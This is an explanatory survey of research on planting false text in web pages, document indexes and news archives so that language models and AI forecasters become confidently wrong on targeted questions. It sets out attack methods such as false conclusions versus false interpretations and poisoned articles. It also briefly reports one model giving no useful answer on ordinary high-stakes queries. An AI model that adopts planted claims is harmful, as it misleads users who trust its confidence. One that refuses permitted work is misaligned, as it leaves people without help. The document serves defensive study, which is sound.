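# Can adversarial context make a language model confidently wrong while it stays calibrated elsewhere?

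## What are calibration and targeted miscalibration?

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's confidence matches how often the forecaster is right. A weather service is well calibrated if rain falls on 60% of the days for which it gave a 60% chance of rain. A language model, a program that generates text, can also attach a probability to each answer. If it is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Many language models now read web pages, documents and the output of other software before they answer, so anyone who can add text to these sources may influence both the answer and its probability. Targeted miscalibration occurs when such text makes a model confidently wrong on questions an attacker has chosen, while its confidence stays reliable on the rest.

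### Three ways to read a model's confidence

Confidence is the probability a model attaches to its answer. Researchers measure it in three ways, which *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) compares. The simplest is to ask the model to state its confidence, so that it writes "80%" or "fairly sure" next to its answer. The second uses token probabilities. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every candidate token before it picks one. High probabilities on the answer's tokens count as high confidence. The third is to ask the model the same question repeatedly, say ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often it gives the same answer.

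These readings can disagree because they measure different things. A stated percentage is generated text, and *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) points out that the human writing models learn from mostly expresses doubt in hedges and seldom in numbers. Token probability measures how likely a string of words is, given everything before it. If the model has just reasoned its way to an answer in writing, the probability of writing that answer again is high whether or not it is correct. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason token probability is poorly calibrated in reasoning models. Agreement among samples measures stability, and a model with a fixed misconception will repeat it in every sample.

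The disagreements are large. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than token probability on the same answers. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared the channels in five small open models and found almost no correlation (0.086) between stated confidence and the other signals. Results even differed between two ways of asking the same models. The models put their confidence at 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, but they passed on 27% of those same questions when a wrong answer lost points and a pass did not.

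Token probability also depends on the preceding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held a set of answers fixed and changed only the text before them. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. So a claim that an attack "raised the model's confidence" is incomplete without the measure used. Text that raises the model's stated confidence might not change how often its sampled answers agree.

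### Calibration and the power to tell right from wrong

Calibration is a property of groups of answers. As Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, stress, it describes how often answers with a given confidence are right and is silent about any single one of them. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

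ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) describes a forecaster who predicts a 40% chance of rain on half the days and a 60% chance on the other half. It rains on 20% of the days in the first group and 80% in the second. The forecast for each group is off by 0.2, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.2.

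Two other measures recur in this literature, the Brier score and AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster does best in expectation by reporting its true belief. AUROC measures discrimination, or how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

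A simple example shows why one measure is not enough. Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get seven right. Model A gives 70% confidence every time. Model B gives 100% confidence on five answers, all of them right, and 40% on the other five, two of which are right.

| | Confidence | Right answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% on all ten | 7 of 10 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
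| Model B | 100% on five, 40% on five | 5 of 5, 2 of 5 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Both are perfectly calibrated. But A's confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust, because it is the same for the three wrong answers as for the seven right ones. B's confidence identifies five answers that need no checking.

Something close to Model A occurs in practice. On 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had all their signals, stated confidence (after a calibration step) had an ECE of 0.037, against 0.070 for agreement among samples. Its ECE was low because it stayed close to the overall success rate of 28%, but it separated right from wrong answers only about half as well as agreement did. Its Brier score was also worse, at 0.171 against 0.147. A model can also rank its answers fairly well but be poorly calibrated. On the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues found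 that a conventionally trained model's token probabilities ranked its answers fairly well (AUROC 0.72) but had an ECE of 0.36. A model they had trained with a Brier-score reward ranked its answers about equally well (0.69) and had an ECE of 0.03.

### How planted text reaches a model

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the standard way to give a model information it did not learn in training. The system fetches documents and places them in the model's context, the text it reads before it answers. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe this as two steps. A retriever takes a question and a collection of documents and returns a few passages. The model then takes the question and the passages and returns an answer and a confidence score. Because the answer and the score both depend on the passages, anyone who can add a passage that the retriever will select can influence both.

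Planted text is content an attacker puts where a model will read it. Besides document collections, *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) lists web pages and tool outputs as places to plant it. A tool is any outside program the model can call, such as a search engine or a database. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who can alter what tools return but cannot touch the model's weights, its internal state or its operator's instructions. They rate the attack most feasible where a RAG system accepts contributions from users or where a model picks third-party tools by their descriptions. They rate it harder against web search, because the attacker must first get a page ranked, and hardest in closed systems.

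The web route requires no technical skill. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, BBC journalist Germain describes how he got both to repeat his made-up claim that he could eat more hot dogs than any other technology reporter. In a Scientific American interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he contrasted this with ordinary search, which shows the page a boast comes from. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports on researchers who posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools tend to cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but most of the researchers' other topics failed to take hold.

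Planted text may give instructions or only make false claims. Instructions are the classic case of indirect prompt injection, which *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) defines as getting a model to follow commands embedded in untrusted outside content. The attack works because applications combine the developer's instructions and third-party material in one stream of ordinary language, with no reliable boundary between them. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the fault as one of authority, since whoever writes a web page may decide what it contains but may not redefine the user's task.

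That argument does not apply to false claims. A page that misreports a price or a date stays within its author's role, and the model is supposed to use the information on pages. Fake shops, for example, can mislead a chatbot without containing any commands. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes tests in which three chatbots sometimes showed users sites that impersonated retailers or sold knockoffs. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57% recommended it and 9% warned against it.

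Sources differ on whether false claims in a document count as prompt injection. Zhan and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from poisoning a document collection with falsehoods, and the Google DeepMind typology that The Decoder summarises puts hidden instructions, authoritative-sounding content and poisoned RAG documents in separate classes. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts misleading claims, as well as instructions, as prompt injection. For questions about confidence, the difference between instructions and claims matters more than which of them is called prompt injection. A system could in principle ignore every instruction in a document and lose nothing, but it cannot ignore every claim. Li and colleagues note, for example, that a model asked to summarise a forum discussion has to use the comments. A model should also become more confident when it reads good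 evidence, and an attacker can use false claims to trigger the same response.

### The attacker's aim, stated formally

Let T be the targeted questions, the ones whose answers or confidence the attacker wants to change. For any set of questions S, define

gap(S) = mean confidence on S − accuracy on S

The attacker wants planted text that makes gap(T) large and leaves the gap on all questions outside T near zero. If a model answers the questions in T with 95% average confidence and gets 10% of them right, gap(T) is 0.85.

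T has to be fixed before the answers come in, because every imperfect model has a large gap on its own mistakes. Model A's three wrong answers have a mean confidence of 0.7 and an accuracy of zero, so their gap is 0.7 even without an attack. Many models are also overconfident when no attacker is present. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* found average stated confidence 60 to 78 points above accuracy in that setting. The effect of an attack is therefore the change in gap(T) from a clean run, which uses the same system and questions without the planted text. Outside T, a gap of zero is a weak requirement, since overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others. A stricter version also requires ECE outside T to stay at its clean value.

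If T makes up 1% of all questions, a rise of 0.85 in gap(T) moves the overall gap by less than 0.01, so the average can hide it. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that one detector, which screens text for injected instructions, had a calibration error of 0.062 over all inputs but 0.907 on the attacks alone. Multicalibration, the theoretical answer to this problem, requires calibration within every group in a specified collection as well as on average.

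### Three outcomes that look alike

Suppose a company's purchasing assistant must identify the cheaper of two suppliers. Without adversarial context, it picks the right one with 90% confidence.

Planted text might lead the model to name the wrong supplier with 92% confidence. This fits the formal statement if it happens across the targeted questions while the model stays calibrated on the others. A wrong answer with 50% confidence is different, because readers can still tell from the low number that the answer may be wrong.

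The assistant might also name the right supplier, but with 55% confidence. Accuracy has not changed, so a count of successful attacks based only on answers would miss this. To catch such cases, Li and colleagues take the questions a model answers correctly in the clean run and sort the results under attack into four groups: right answers whose probability held or rose, right answers whose probability fell, wrong answers below 80% confidence, and wrong answers at or above it. An attack can also raise confidence in a right answer. This improves the Brier score on that question, but the confidence now reflects the attacker's text instead of the evidence.

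The remaining possibility is a general loss of calibration, where confidence stops matching accuracy on every kind of question. This can happen without an attacker. Liu and colleagues found an average ECE above 0.4 when four open models answered from ordinary Wikipedia passages. Users can often correct for a general loss once they have measured it. In Hu and Wu's rain example, a person who has kept records learns that a forecast of "40%" means a 20% chance of rain and "60%" means 80%. This correction doesn't work against targeted miscalibration, because "95%" corresponds to a different accuracy on the targeted questions than on the rest, and the user does not know which questions are targeted.

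### Why selectivity matters at a threshold

Many systems act on a model's answer automatically when its confidence exceeds a threshold and send the rest to a person for review. Brom and Weigang prove that, for a calibrated model, the threshold that minimizes cost is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of a wrong action. If a review costs $10 and a wrong action costs $200, the system should act on answers with confidence above 95%.

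When a decision depends on whether a forecast reaches a threshold, the size of a distortion matters less than whether it moves the forecast across that threshold. Hu and Wu's forecaster has an ECE of 0.2, yet someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 50% loses nothing, because the stated and true frequencies are on the same side of 50%. An attacker can cause real losses with a distortion that barely changes the ECE if it moves forecasts across the threshold.

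Suppose 600 of 1,000 questions clear the 95% threshold, and 582 of those 600 answers are right. An attacker picks five questions that would have gone to a human reviewer and gets the model to answer them wrongly with 98% confidence. Accuracy among accepted answers falls from 97.0% to 96.2%, and the five questions cost the company $1,000 in wrong actions instead of $50 in reviews. An auditor who checks 50 accepted answers at random has about a 35% chance of drawing any of the five, and would expect one or two ordinary mistakes in the sample regardless. If the attacker had instead disrupted calibration on all questions, so that only 70% of accepted answers were right, the same audit would find about 15 errors and the company would stop accepting answers without review. The attack on five questions therefore works only while the company has good reason to trust the other 600 answers.

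## Can planted text make a model confidently wrong?

Planted text can make a model confidently wrong in most of the systems researchers have tested. Researchers ask questions with known answers, with and without the planted text, and compare how far accuracy and confidence fall. In most of these experiments, confidence fell much less than accuracy, and in one case it rose.

### False comments on a web page

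Li and colleagues took the most detailed measurements, on four decision models, which pick from a fixed list of actions and return a probability for each without writing out any reasoning first. Developers use such models where speed matters, for instance to choose which button a program should click on a web page. Two were versions of Jev, which TypeSafe trained specifically to return probabilities that match outcomes. The others were OpenAI's Luna Decisions and Microsoft Decision-1.

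Each of the 1,440 tasks was a small web page with some figures, a comment from an outsider and two to four answer buttons. The model had to do a calculation with the figures, such as a comparison, a sum or a percentage, and click the right answer. The attacker could change only the comment. Li and colleagues prepared three versions of every page. One had a clean comment, which contained no claim about the answer, and the other two had different kinds of false claim. The clean comment served as a placebo, so any difference in the results must come from the false claim.

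Planted text can state a false conclusion, which gives the model the wrong answer directly, or a false interpretation, which misstates what the figures mean so that the model calculates the wrong answer itself. If a purchasing assistant is comparing two quotes, a false conclusion might be a comment that the more expensive supplier is cheaper, and a false interpretation might be a comment wrongly saying that one quote is in another currency.

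Each cell below gives accuracy, mean confidence and ECE, in percent.

| Model | Clean page | False conclusion | False interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 94.8 / 93.0 / 2.2 | 36.8 / 83.4 / 47.2 | 36.6 / 76.0 / 41.1 |
| Jev 1.14 | 96.5 / 95.4 / 1.7 | 80.5 / 86.5 / 6.9 | 27.2 / 79.9 / 52.8 |
| Luna Decisions | 79.0 / 76.6 / 3.4 | 33.8 / 79.4 / 45.7 | 45.0 / 54.8 / 11.8 |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 93.6 / 90.4 / 3.3 | 43.0 / 89.3 / 46.9 | 40.4 / 79.0 / 38.6 |

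All four models were well calibrated on clean pages, with an average ECE of 2.6%. False conclusions raised the average to 36.7%, and false interpretations to 36.1%. False conclusions lowered Jev 1.13's accuracy by 58 points but its confidence by only 10. Luna Decisions became slightly more confident under false conclusions, while its accuracy fell by more than half.

Two of the eight combinations came out differently. Jev 1.14 mostly resisted false conclusions, with 80% accuracy and an ECE of 6.9%, but it had the worst result in the table under false interpretations, so a model that resists one kind of claim may not resist the other. Luna Decisions gave many wrong answers under false interpretations, but its confidence fell from 77% to 55% as its accuracy fell from 79% to 45%, which would have given users good reason to check its answers.

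Li and colleagues' headline success rate of 81% counts a task as a success if either false comment led the model to the attacker's chosen answer. An attacker who can plant only one comment would do worse. Averaged over the four models, false conclusions succeeded on about 50% of tasks and false interpretations on about 57%.

The success of each kind of claim also depended on the task's difficulty, which Li and colleagues graded into eight levels. False conclusions succeeded more often on hard tasks, and false interpretations on easy ones. For Jev 1.13, ECE under false conclusions rose from 23% at the easiest level to 74% at the hardest, while under false interpretations it fell from 68% to 20%.

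They argue that a model that cannot do a hard calculation in one step falls back on the answer it finds on the page. On an easy task, the model can work out the answer itself, which protects it against a false conclusion but not against a false interpretation, because it then does correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. An attacker who can guess how hard a question is for the model could therefore choose the kind of claim more likely to mislead it. Of the tasks that Jev 1.13 got right on pages without planted claims, it got only 13% right under both kinds of claim.

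### Why a higher threshold did not help

Li and colleagues sort outcomes into four groups, which shows how many of the new errors a confidence threshold would catch. The table shows four of the eight combinations, as percentages of the answers that were right on clean pages.

| Model and claim | Right, probability held or rose | Right, probability fell | Wrong, below 80% confidence | Wrong, 80% or above |
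|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13, false conclusion | 1.3 | 37.3 | 15.2 | 46.2 |
| Microsoft Decision-1, false conclusion | 2.4 | 43.1 | 8.2 | 46.3 |
| Jev 1.14, false conclusion | 12.9 | 69.6 | 9.1 | 8.4 |
| Luna Decisions, false interpretation | 2.6 | 50.0 | 39.8 | 7.6 |

In six of the eight combinations, most of the wrong answers would have passed an 80% confidence threshold. The exceptions are the same two as before. For Luna Decisions under false interpretations, that threshold would have stopped 84% of the new errors.

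Raising the confidence threshold increased Jev 1.13's error rate on pages with a false conclusion. On those pages, 75% of its answers with at least 80% confidence were wrong, and 96% of those with at least 95% confidence. On clean pages, the error rate fell from 0.7% at the lower threshold to 0.2% at the higher one.

The second column of the table suggests why. Even when the model kept the right answer, that answer's probability usually fell because the comment contradicted it. The wrong answers agreed with the comment and kept their high confidence. A confidence threshold therefore removes many of the right answers and keeps the wrong ones. The published counts imply that, under false conclusions, Jev 1.13's answers were right 25% of the time above 80% confidence and 59% of the time below it.

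These are artificial tasks, and the attacker knew each question and its correct answer in advance. The models also could not reason in writing before answering. A related chat model that briefly reasoned this way made far fewer errors, so the rates in the tables do not apply to models that reason first.

### One false article among thousands

Li and colleagues' pages always included the correct figures. A search agent is a model that has to find its own evidence, and it can look further when sources disagree. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, tested whether agents do look further. They generated four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, about invented laws, organisations and events, so that no model could know the answers from training. They also dropped every question that GPT-5 answered correctly without searching in at least two of four attempts.

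Six models then answered the remaining 587 questions, ten times each, with and without an attack. The attack placed one false article at the top of the first set of search results and removed nothing from the index. Several independent articles typically supported the true answer, and the models could search and read for up to 100 rounds. Their instructions warned that some sources were unreliable and advised them to cross-check.

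Under the attack, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%, o1's from 39.0% to 8.4% and GPT-4o's from 27.2% to 3.8%. The two smallest models got almost nothing right even without the attack, so their results are no use for judging its effect.

The agents hardly searched more when the sources conflicted. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 searches and article reads per question without the false article and 6.61 with it. Shah and Ozgur describe a typical failure in which GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and repeated the article's figure with 90% confidence. But in some runs GPT-5 read five or six articles, including truthful ones, and still chose the false figure.

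Each model also stated its confidence from 0 to 100. Confidence stayed high as accuracy fell, and both ECE and the Brier score got worse for all four models that could do the task. Shah and Ozgur show these calibration results only in charts, so the accuracy figures are firmer evidence. They also didn't run a control with a harmless extra article. But a 47-point drop is too large to be ordinary variation between runs, since GPT-5's average varied by only about three points either way.

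People did much better on a small sample of 50 questions from one of the worlds, scoring 98% without the false article and 93% with it. Shah and Ozgur present this as a check that the questions were solvable. It is weak evidence for anything more, because the participants knew that the world was fictional and that some articles might be false. They also appear to have seen each question twice, once without the false article, which may have helped them.

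All six models date from 2024 and 2025. Tests on newer systems show that the weakness persists, though they mostly measure whether a system adopts a false claim, not how confident it is. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search at length and then write a report, using three models from 2026 in two open-source systems, along with Google's Gemini Deep Research. A single false document raised the share of reports that endorsed its conclusion from 0% to 54.7% on average.

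Shah and Ozgur suspect that models trust an article because it ranks first, but they tested no other position. Zhu and colleagues varied the position and found almost no effect. Adoption averaged 66.2% with the false documents at the front of the search results, 65.5% with them spread through the list and 64.5% with them at the back. An attacker may therefore only need to get false documents somewhere into the results that the agent sees.

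Apparent support for a claim may matter more than its rank. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, exposed ten agents to made-up brands. They presented the same false claim as a bare assertion, inside an ordinary-looking guide or review, or with seemingly independent evidence such as ratings and certifications. The agents got worse at recognising the false evidence as it looked better supported. However, they were less likely to end up recommending the brands when they searched step by step than when they received all the retrieved pages at once.

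Models differ greatly in how often they accept planted claims. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) reports 18 tests in which planted sources promoted nonexistent add-ons for AI agents. GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 of them and GPT-5.5 accepted 16, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none. But some of Claude's resistance was indiscriminate. It gave no useful answer in any of ten high-stakes scenarios with ordinary search results and no attack.

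### Changing the style and keeping the claims

An attacker can also change an article's style without changing its claims. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, asked three open models to label news articles as real or fake. They measured each model's confidence by the token probability of its answer. They used articles from three existing collections and versions that GPT-3.5 had rewritten for an earlier project. The rewriting gave fake articles the style of CNN or The New York Times and real ones the style of a tabloid.

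The rewritten articles cut accuracy to between 56% and 69% of its original level. ECE rose by 0.23 to 0.35 across all nine pairings of a model with a collection. In every pairing, the most damaging of four sets of rewrites pushed accuracy below 50%, which is worse than random guessing. For example, Llama-3-8B began with 87% accuracy and an ECE of only 0.016 on one collection, but its accuracy fell to 37% on the most damaging set.

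Singh and colleagues also measured the models' predictions and confidence after each layer, or stage, of computation. On the original articles, the models became overconfident in the upper layers, and the last few layers corrected this. On the rewritten articles, this correction failed, and confidence stayed high while accuracy was at or below chance.

When GPT-3.5 rewrote articles in a sensational or emotional tone, ECE rose by 0.22 to 0.40. Neutral or objective rewrites changed it by between −0.03 and +0.10, so rewriting alone was not enough to cause the larger increases. Singh and colleagues suggest that an alarmist tone makes every article look fake, which removes the cues that the models use to tell real articles from fake ones.

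This experiment is weaker evidence about planted text than the others. A single model produced all the rewrites, and its sensational articles may sound unusually alike. Singh and colleagues did not test the models on another task with the same rewrites, such as naming the topic, so they cannot rule out that unfamiliar prose hurts the models on any task. The attacker here alters the article being judged, whereas planted text in a RAG system appears alongside other evidence. The result is most relevant to systems that judge whether a document is trustworthy.

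### Targeted and untargeted questions in one index

The three experiments that measured confidence applied the attack to every question in the attacked run. Each shows that a model can be well calibrated, or at least better calibrated, in one run and badly wrong in another. Targeted miscalibration requires the same system to be badly wrong on the targeted questions while it stays calibrated on the rest. This is almost automatic with Li and colleagues' pages, because each decision is a separate request and a comment on one page cannot affect the next. It is harder with a shared document collection, because passages planted for one question may turn up when the system answers another.

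*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis, tested such a collection with 150 questions about UK building regulations, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. The system used LightRAG, an open-source RAG framework that retrieves passages along with a graph of facts extracted from them. The attack planted five passages with a wrong value for each of 75 questions and left the other 75 alone. A DeepSeek model answered every question three times and rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. In the ECE calculation, a rating of 1 counted as 0% and a rating of 5 as 100%.

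Under attack, ECE over all 150 questions rose from 0.104 to 0.309, and AUROC fell from 0.650 to 0.489. The model's ratings had weakly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and now they did no better than chance. The model still gave its top rating to 75% of its answers, down from 95%, but only 62% of those top-rated answers were right, down from 91%.

But 62% is an average over two very different groups of questions. On the targeted questions, the model gave its top rating to 134 answers, and only 11.9% of them were right. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 189 top-rated answers to the untargeted questions, of which about 183, or 97%, were right. If the top rating counts as 100% confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy for top-rated answers is 0.88 on the targeted questions and 0.03 on the rest. Of all the experiments here, this one comes closest to targeted miscalibration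 as the formal statement defines it.

Within the targeted questions, wrong answers also tended to have higher confidence ratings than right ones (AUROC 0.188). Jev 1.13 showed the same reversal under false conclusions. In both cases, a right answer had to contradict the planted text.

In these figures, an answer counted as right only if it contained every required value, so some of the wrong answers were just incomplete. In the thesis's main runs of the same attack, about 60% of answers to targeted questions matched none of the required values, but only about a quarter gave the attacker's value instead.

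The scoring could also count wrong answers as right. In three further cases, He planted a made-up notice that a regulation had changed. All 18 answers repeated the false value as current, but many were scored as right because they also mentioned the correct value, as the superseded one.

The attack may have slightly reduced accuracy on the untargeted questions. In the main runs, accuracy on them was 4 points lower than without the attack, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of 9.1 points to a gain of 0.7. The drop was more clearly confined to targeted questions in a further run without LightRAG's graph, where accuracy fell from 92% to 71% on those questions and from 94.5% to 94.4% on the others. The results for that run cover only accuracy.

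The confidence ratings come from one model and one index, in a batch run after the thesis's preregistered experiments. The thesis reports the clean ratings only for all 150 questions together, so the 97% has no direct baseline on the same 75 untargeted questions. The 97% does show that top ratings on untargeted questions were still reliable during the attack, while targeted answers with top ratings were almost always wrong.

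## Can planted news steer probability forecasts?

Forecasting is the clearest test of whether planted text can corrupt a model's confidence, because a forecast is itself a probability. A model that gives a company a 15% chance of failing this year is 85% confident that the company will survive. The event has not happened yet, so the model cannot look up the answer and has to weigh the evidence it finds. Once the outcome is known, researchers can score the probability against it.

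Two teams attacked AI forecasters by adding false articles to the news archives the forecasters search. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) scored the resulting probabilities against real outcomes, but its forecasters used small, weak models. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested stronger models and copies of two leading systems, but mainly measured the direction of each forecast. In both experiments, one false article was often enough to move a forecast to the attacker's side.

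### How a forecasting system reads the news

Lu and Zhang's forecasters follow a design from *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). A model first turns the question into search queries, partly by splitting it into smaller questions. For an election, these might cover campaign funds and the economy as well as the polls. News services return articles, and a model rates the relevance of each, drops the less relevant ones and summarises the rest. The forecasting model then reads the summaries, lists reasons the event might or might not happen, and gives a probability. The system repeats this last step several times and averages the results in a way that limits the influence of extreme forecasts.

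This system had a Brier score of 0.179 on questions from forecasting platforms. The best model without news scored 0.208, the platforms' human crowds scored 0.149, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Later systems search more widely. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several agents search and forecast independently. A supervising model investigates their disagreements, and a statistical correction pushes overcautious forecasts away from 50%. On 76 questions from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, search improved the Brier score from 0.116 to 0.085. The entry from Elon Musk's company xAI is a simpler system that gives one model search tools and averages eight forecasts, according to *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds).

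Both systems have competed on ForecastBench, a public benchmark that compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The comparison is approximate because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

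Search makes these systems accurate, but it also exposes them to planted text, because a relevance rating does not measure whether an article is true. Repeating the forecast from the same summaries offers little protection, since it averages out random variation in the model's judgement but leaves the false evidence in place.

### False articles in an archive of 17 million

Lu and Zhang took 500 ForecastBench questions whose outcomes were already known. They set a forecast date for each question and let the system retrieve only articles that a web crawler had collected in the 60 days before that date. The archive held 17.4 million genuine articles. Because they used the crawler's date rather than the date printed on each article, later news could not reveal the outcome.

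The attacker in this experiment can publish articles but cannot see or change the model, the search system or its queries. A language model wrote the false articles, which reported invented developments that supported "yes" or "no". Lu and Zhang added these articles to a private copy of the archive without publishing them.

The three forecasters tested all used open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Two used Qwen2.5-7B. One was a basic version, and the other was a "calibrated" version that kept fewer articles and was instructed to remember that most such events do not happen. The third used Hermes-3-8B.

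Both attack studies measure the reversal rate, the share of forecasts initially opposed to the attacker's side that switch to it. Even without an attack, 12% of forecasts crossed 50% when Lu and Zhang reran the basic forecaster with a new random seed. As a placebo, they also added five balanced articles on each question's topic.

One article supporting "yes" reversed 56% of the basic forecaster's "no" forecasts. Three articles reversed 70%, five reversed 74%, and ten reversed 89%. Five balanced articles, used as a placebo, changed 30% of the same forecasts to "yes", so the false claims accounted for 44 of the 74 percentage points in the five-article result. Lu and Zhang did not run a placebo with one balanced article, so the 56% has no exact comparison.

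The calibrated version was the most accurate of the three before the attack. The table shows its results with five added articles.

| Added articles | Opposing forecasts reversed | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.184 |
| Balanced | 23% upward, 24% downward | 0.227 |
| Supporting "yes" | 77% | 0.432 |
| Supporting "no" | 65% | 0.177 |
| Against the clean forecast | 73% | 0.372 |

In the last row, the attacker pushed every forecast towards the opposite side of 50%. This doubled the Brier score from 0.184 to 0.372, and the placebo alone accounts for 0.043 of the 0.188 increase. Articles supporting "no" reversed most forecasts that leaned "yes" but slightly improved the score, because 85% of the questions resolved "no". The harm to accuracy therefore depends on how often the attacker pushes towards the wrong answer.

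Only 15% of the 500 events happened, but the calibrated forecaster gave them an average probability of 39% even on clean runs. Articles supporting "yes" raised this average by 29 points, to about 68%, which widened the gap between the average forecast and the actual frequency from 24 points to 53. ECE is never smaller than this gap, so the published averages imply that it rose from 0.242 to at least about 0.53. Balanced articles raised the average forecast by only 7 points.

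The balanced articles used as a placebo could also influence forecasts. One that Lu and Zhang print, about the cryptocurrency company Tether, reports subpoenas from two regulators and a missed reserve requirement. Subtracting the placebo's effect may therefore understate the effect of the false articles.

### From 15% to 95%

The most extreme example also involves Tether, the company whose digital coin is meant to keep a value of one dollar. The question was whether Tether would become insolvent in 2025. The basic forecaster gave this a 15% chance on a clean run, and the prediction market gave it 9%. Lu and Zhang then added five false articles about missing reserves and findings by regulators. The forecast rose to 95%, and in its reasoning, the model treated the articles as confirmed news.

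Tether did not become insolvent, so the outcome counts as 0:

- Clean forecast: (0.15 − 0)² = 0.0225
- Attacked forecast: (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025

The attack moved the model from 85% confidence in the right answer to 95% confidence in the wrong one, which made its squared error 40 times as large. Someone who trusted the attacked forecast would have been willing to pay up to 95 cents for a contract that paid a dollar if Tether failed. The market price was about 9 cents, and the contract paid nothing.

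The attack can also lower a high forecast. The basic forecaster gave a 95% chance that director Denis Villeneuve's next film would be related to *Dune*, and it was. After the attack, the forecaster gave 15%.

Lu and Zhang chose these cases from the largest shifts they found, and most forecasts moved much less. One article raised the basic forecaster's probabilities by 13 points on average. That forecaster's clean forecasts averaged 49%, so many probably started close to 50%. A move from 45% to 55% counts as a reversal, just as Tether's move from 15% to 95% does, so a high reversal rate alone does not mean that a model became confidently wrong.

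### Rank and the share of what the model reads

The forecasts shifted more when the false articles were more prominent in the search results. In the five-article runs, the basic forecaster's probability rose by 26 points on average when a false article ranked first. It rose by 8 points when the highest-ranked false article came seventh to twentieth, and hardly at all when the search returned none. It rose by 39 points when false articles made up at least three quarters of the documents the model kept.

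These comparisons do not isolate the effect of rank, because Lu and Zhang did not move the same article up and down the list. An article that ranks first may also fit the question better or face less competition from genuine news. Zhu and colleagues did vary the position of false documents and found almost no effect on research agents. High rank may therefore matter mainly because it makes a model more likely to read the article.

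The search found the false articles for 84% of the pairs of questions and articles. They averaged 5.8 out of 6 for relevance, against 3.4 for genuine articles. They were written for the question, so they looked more relevant than news written for general readers. The publisher's name on an article did not affect the forecast.

The main weakness of this experiment is that even without an attack, the best forecaster did worse than giving every event a 15% chance, which scores 0.127, and much worse than the market prices, which scored 0.074. The basic forecaster scored 0.159 without news and 0.250 with genuine news, so it handled real articles badly too. Lu and Zhang show that planted news can make poor probabilities much worse, but they did not test its effect on a well-calibrated forecaster.

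*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in an 8-billion-parameter model trained for forecasting. The researchers placed one misleading article in the prompt for each of 489 questions. The model adopted the false evidence and openly cited it on 81% of the questions, and mentioned the article but resisted it on 15%.

### What stronger models do with one article

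Zhang and Stadie tested whether better models would be harder to mislead. They used 183 questions about stock returns and 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and economic data. They tested five models they describe as frontier models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. All but Claude also answered the prediction-market questions. The attacker knew only the question and published one article about an invented event. The article contained no instructions to the model and no forecast.

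An attack can fail because the search misses the planted article or because the article doesn't change the model's forecast. To tell these apart, Zhang and Stadie ran the attack in two ways. In forced placement, they put the article first among five passages in the model's context. In natural retrieval, they only added it to the archive and let the system search as usual.

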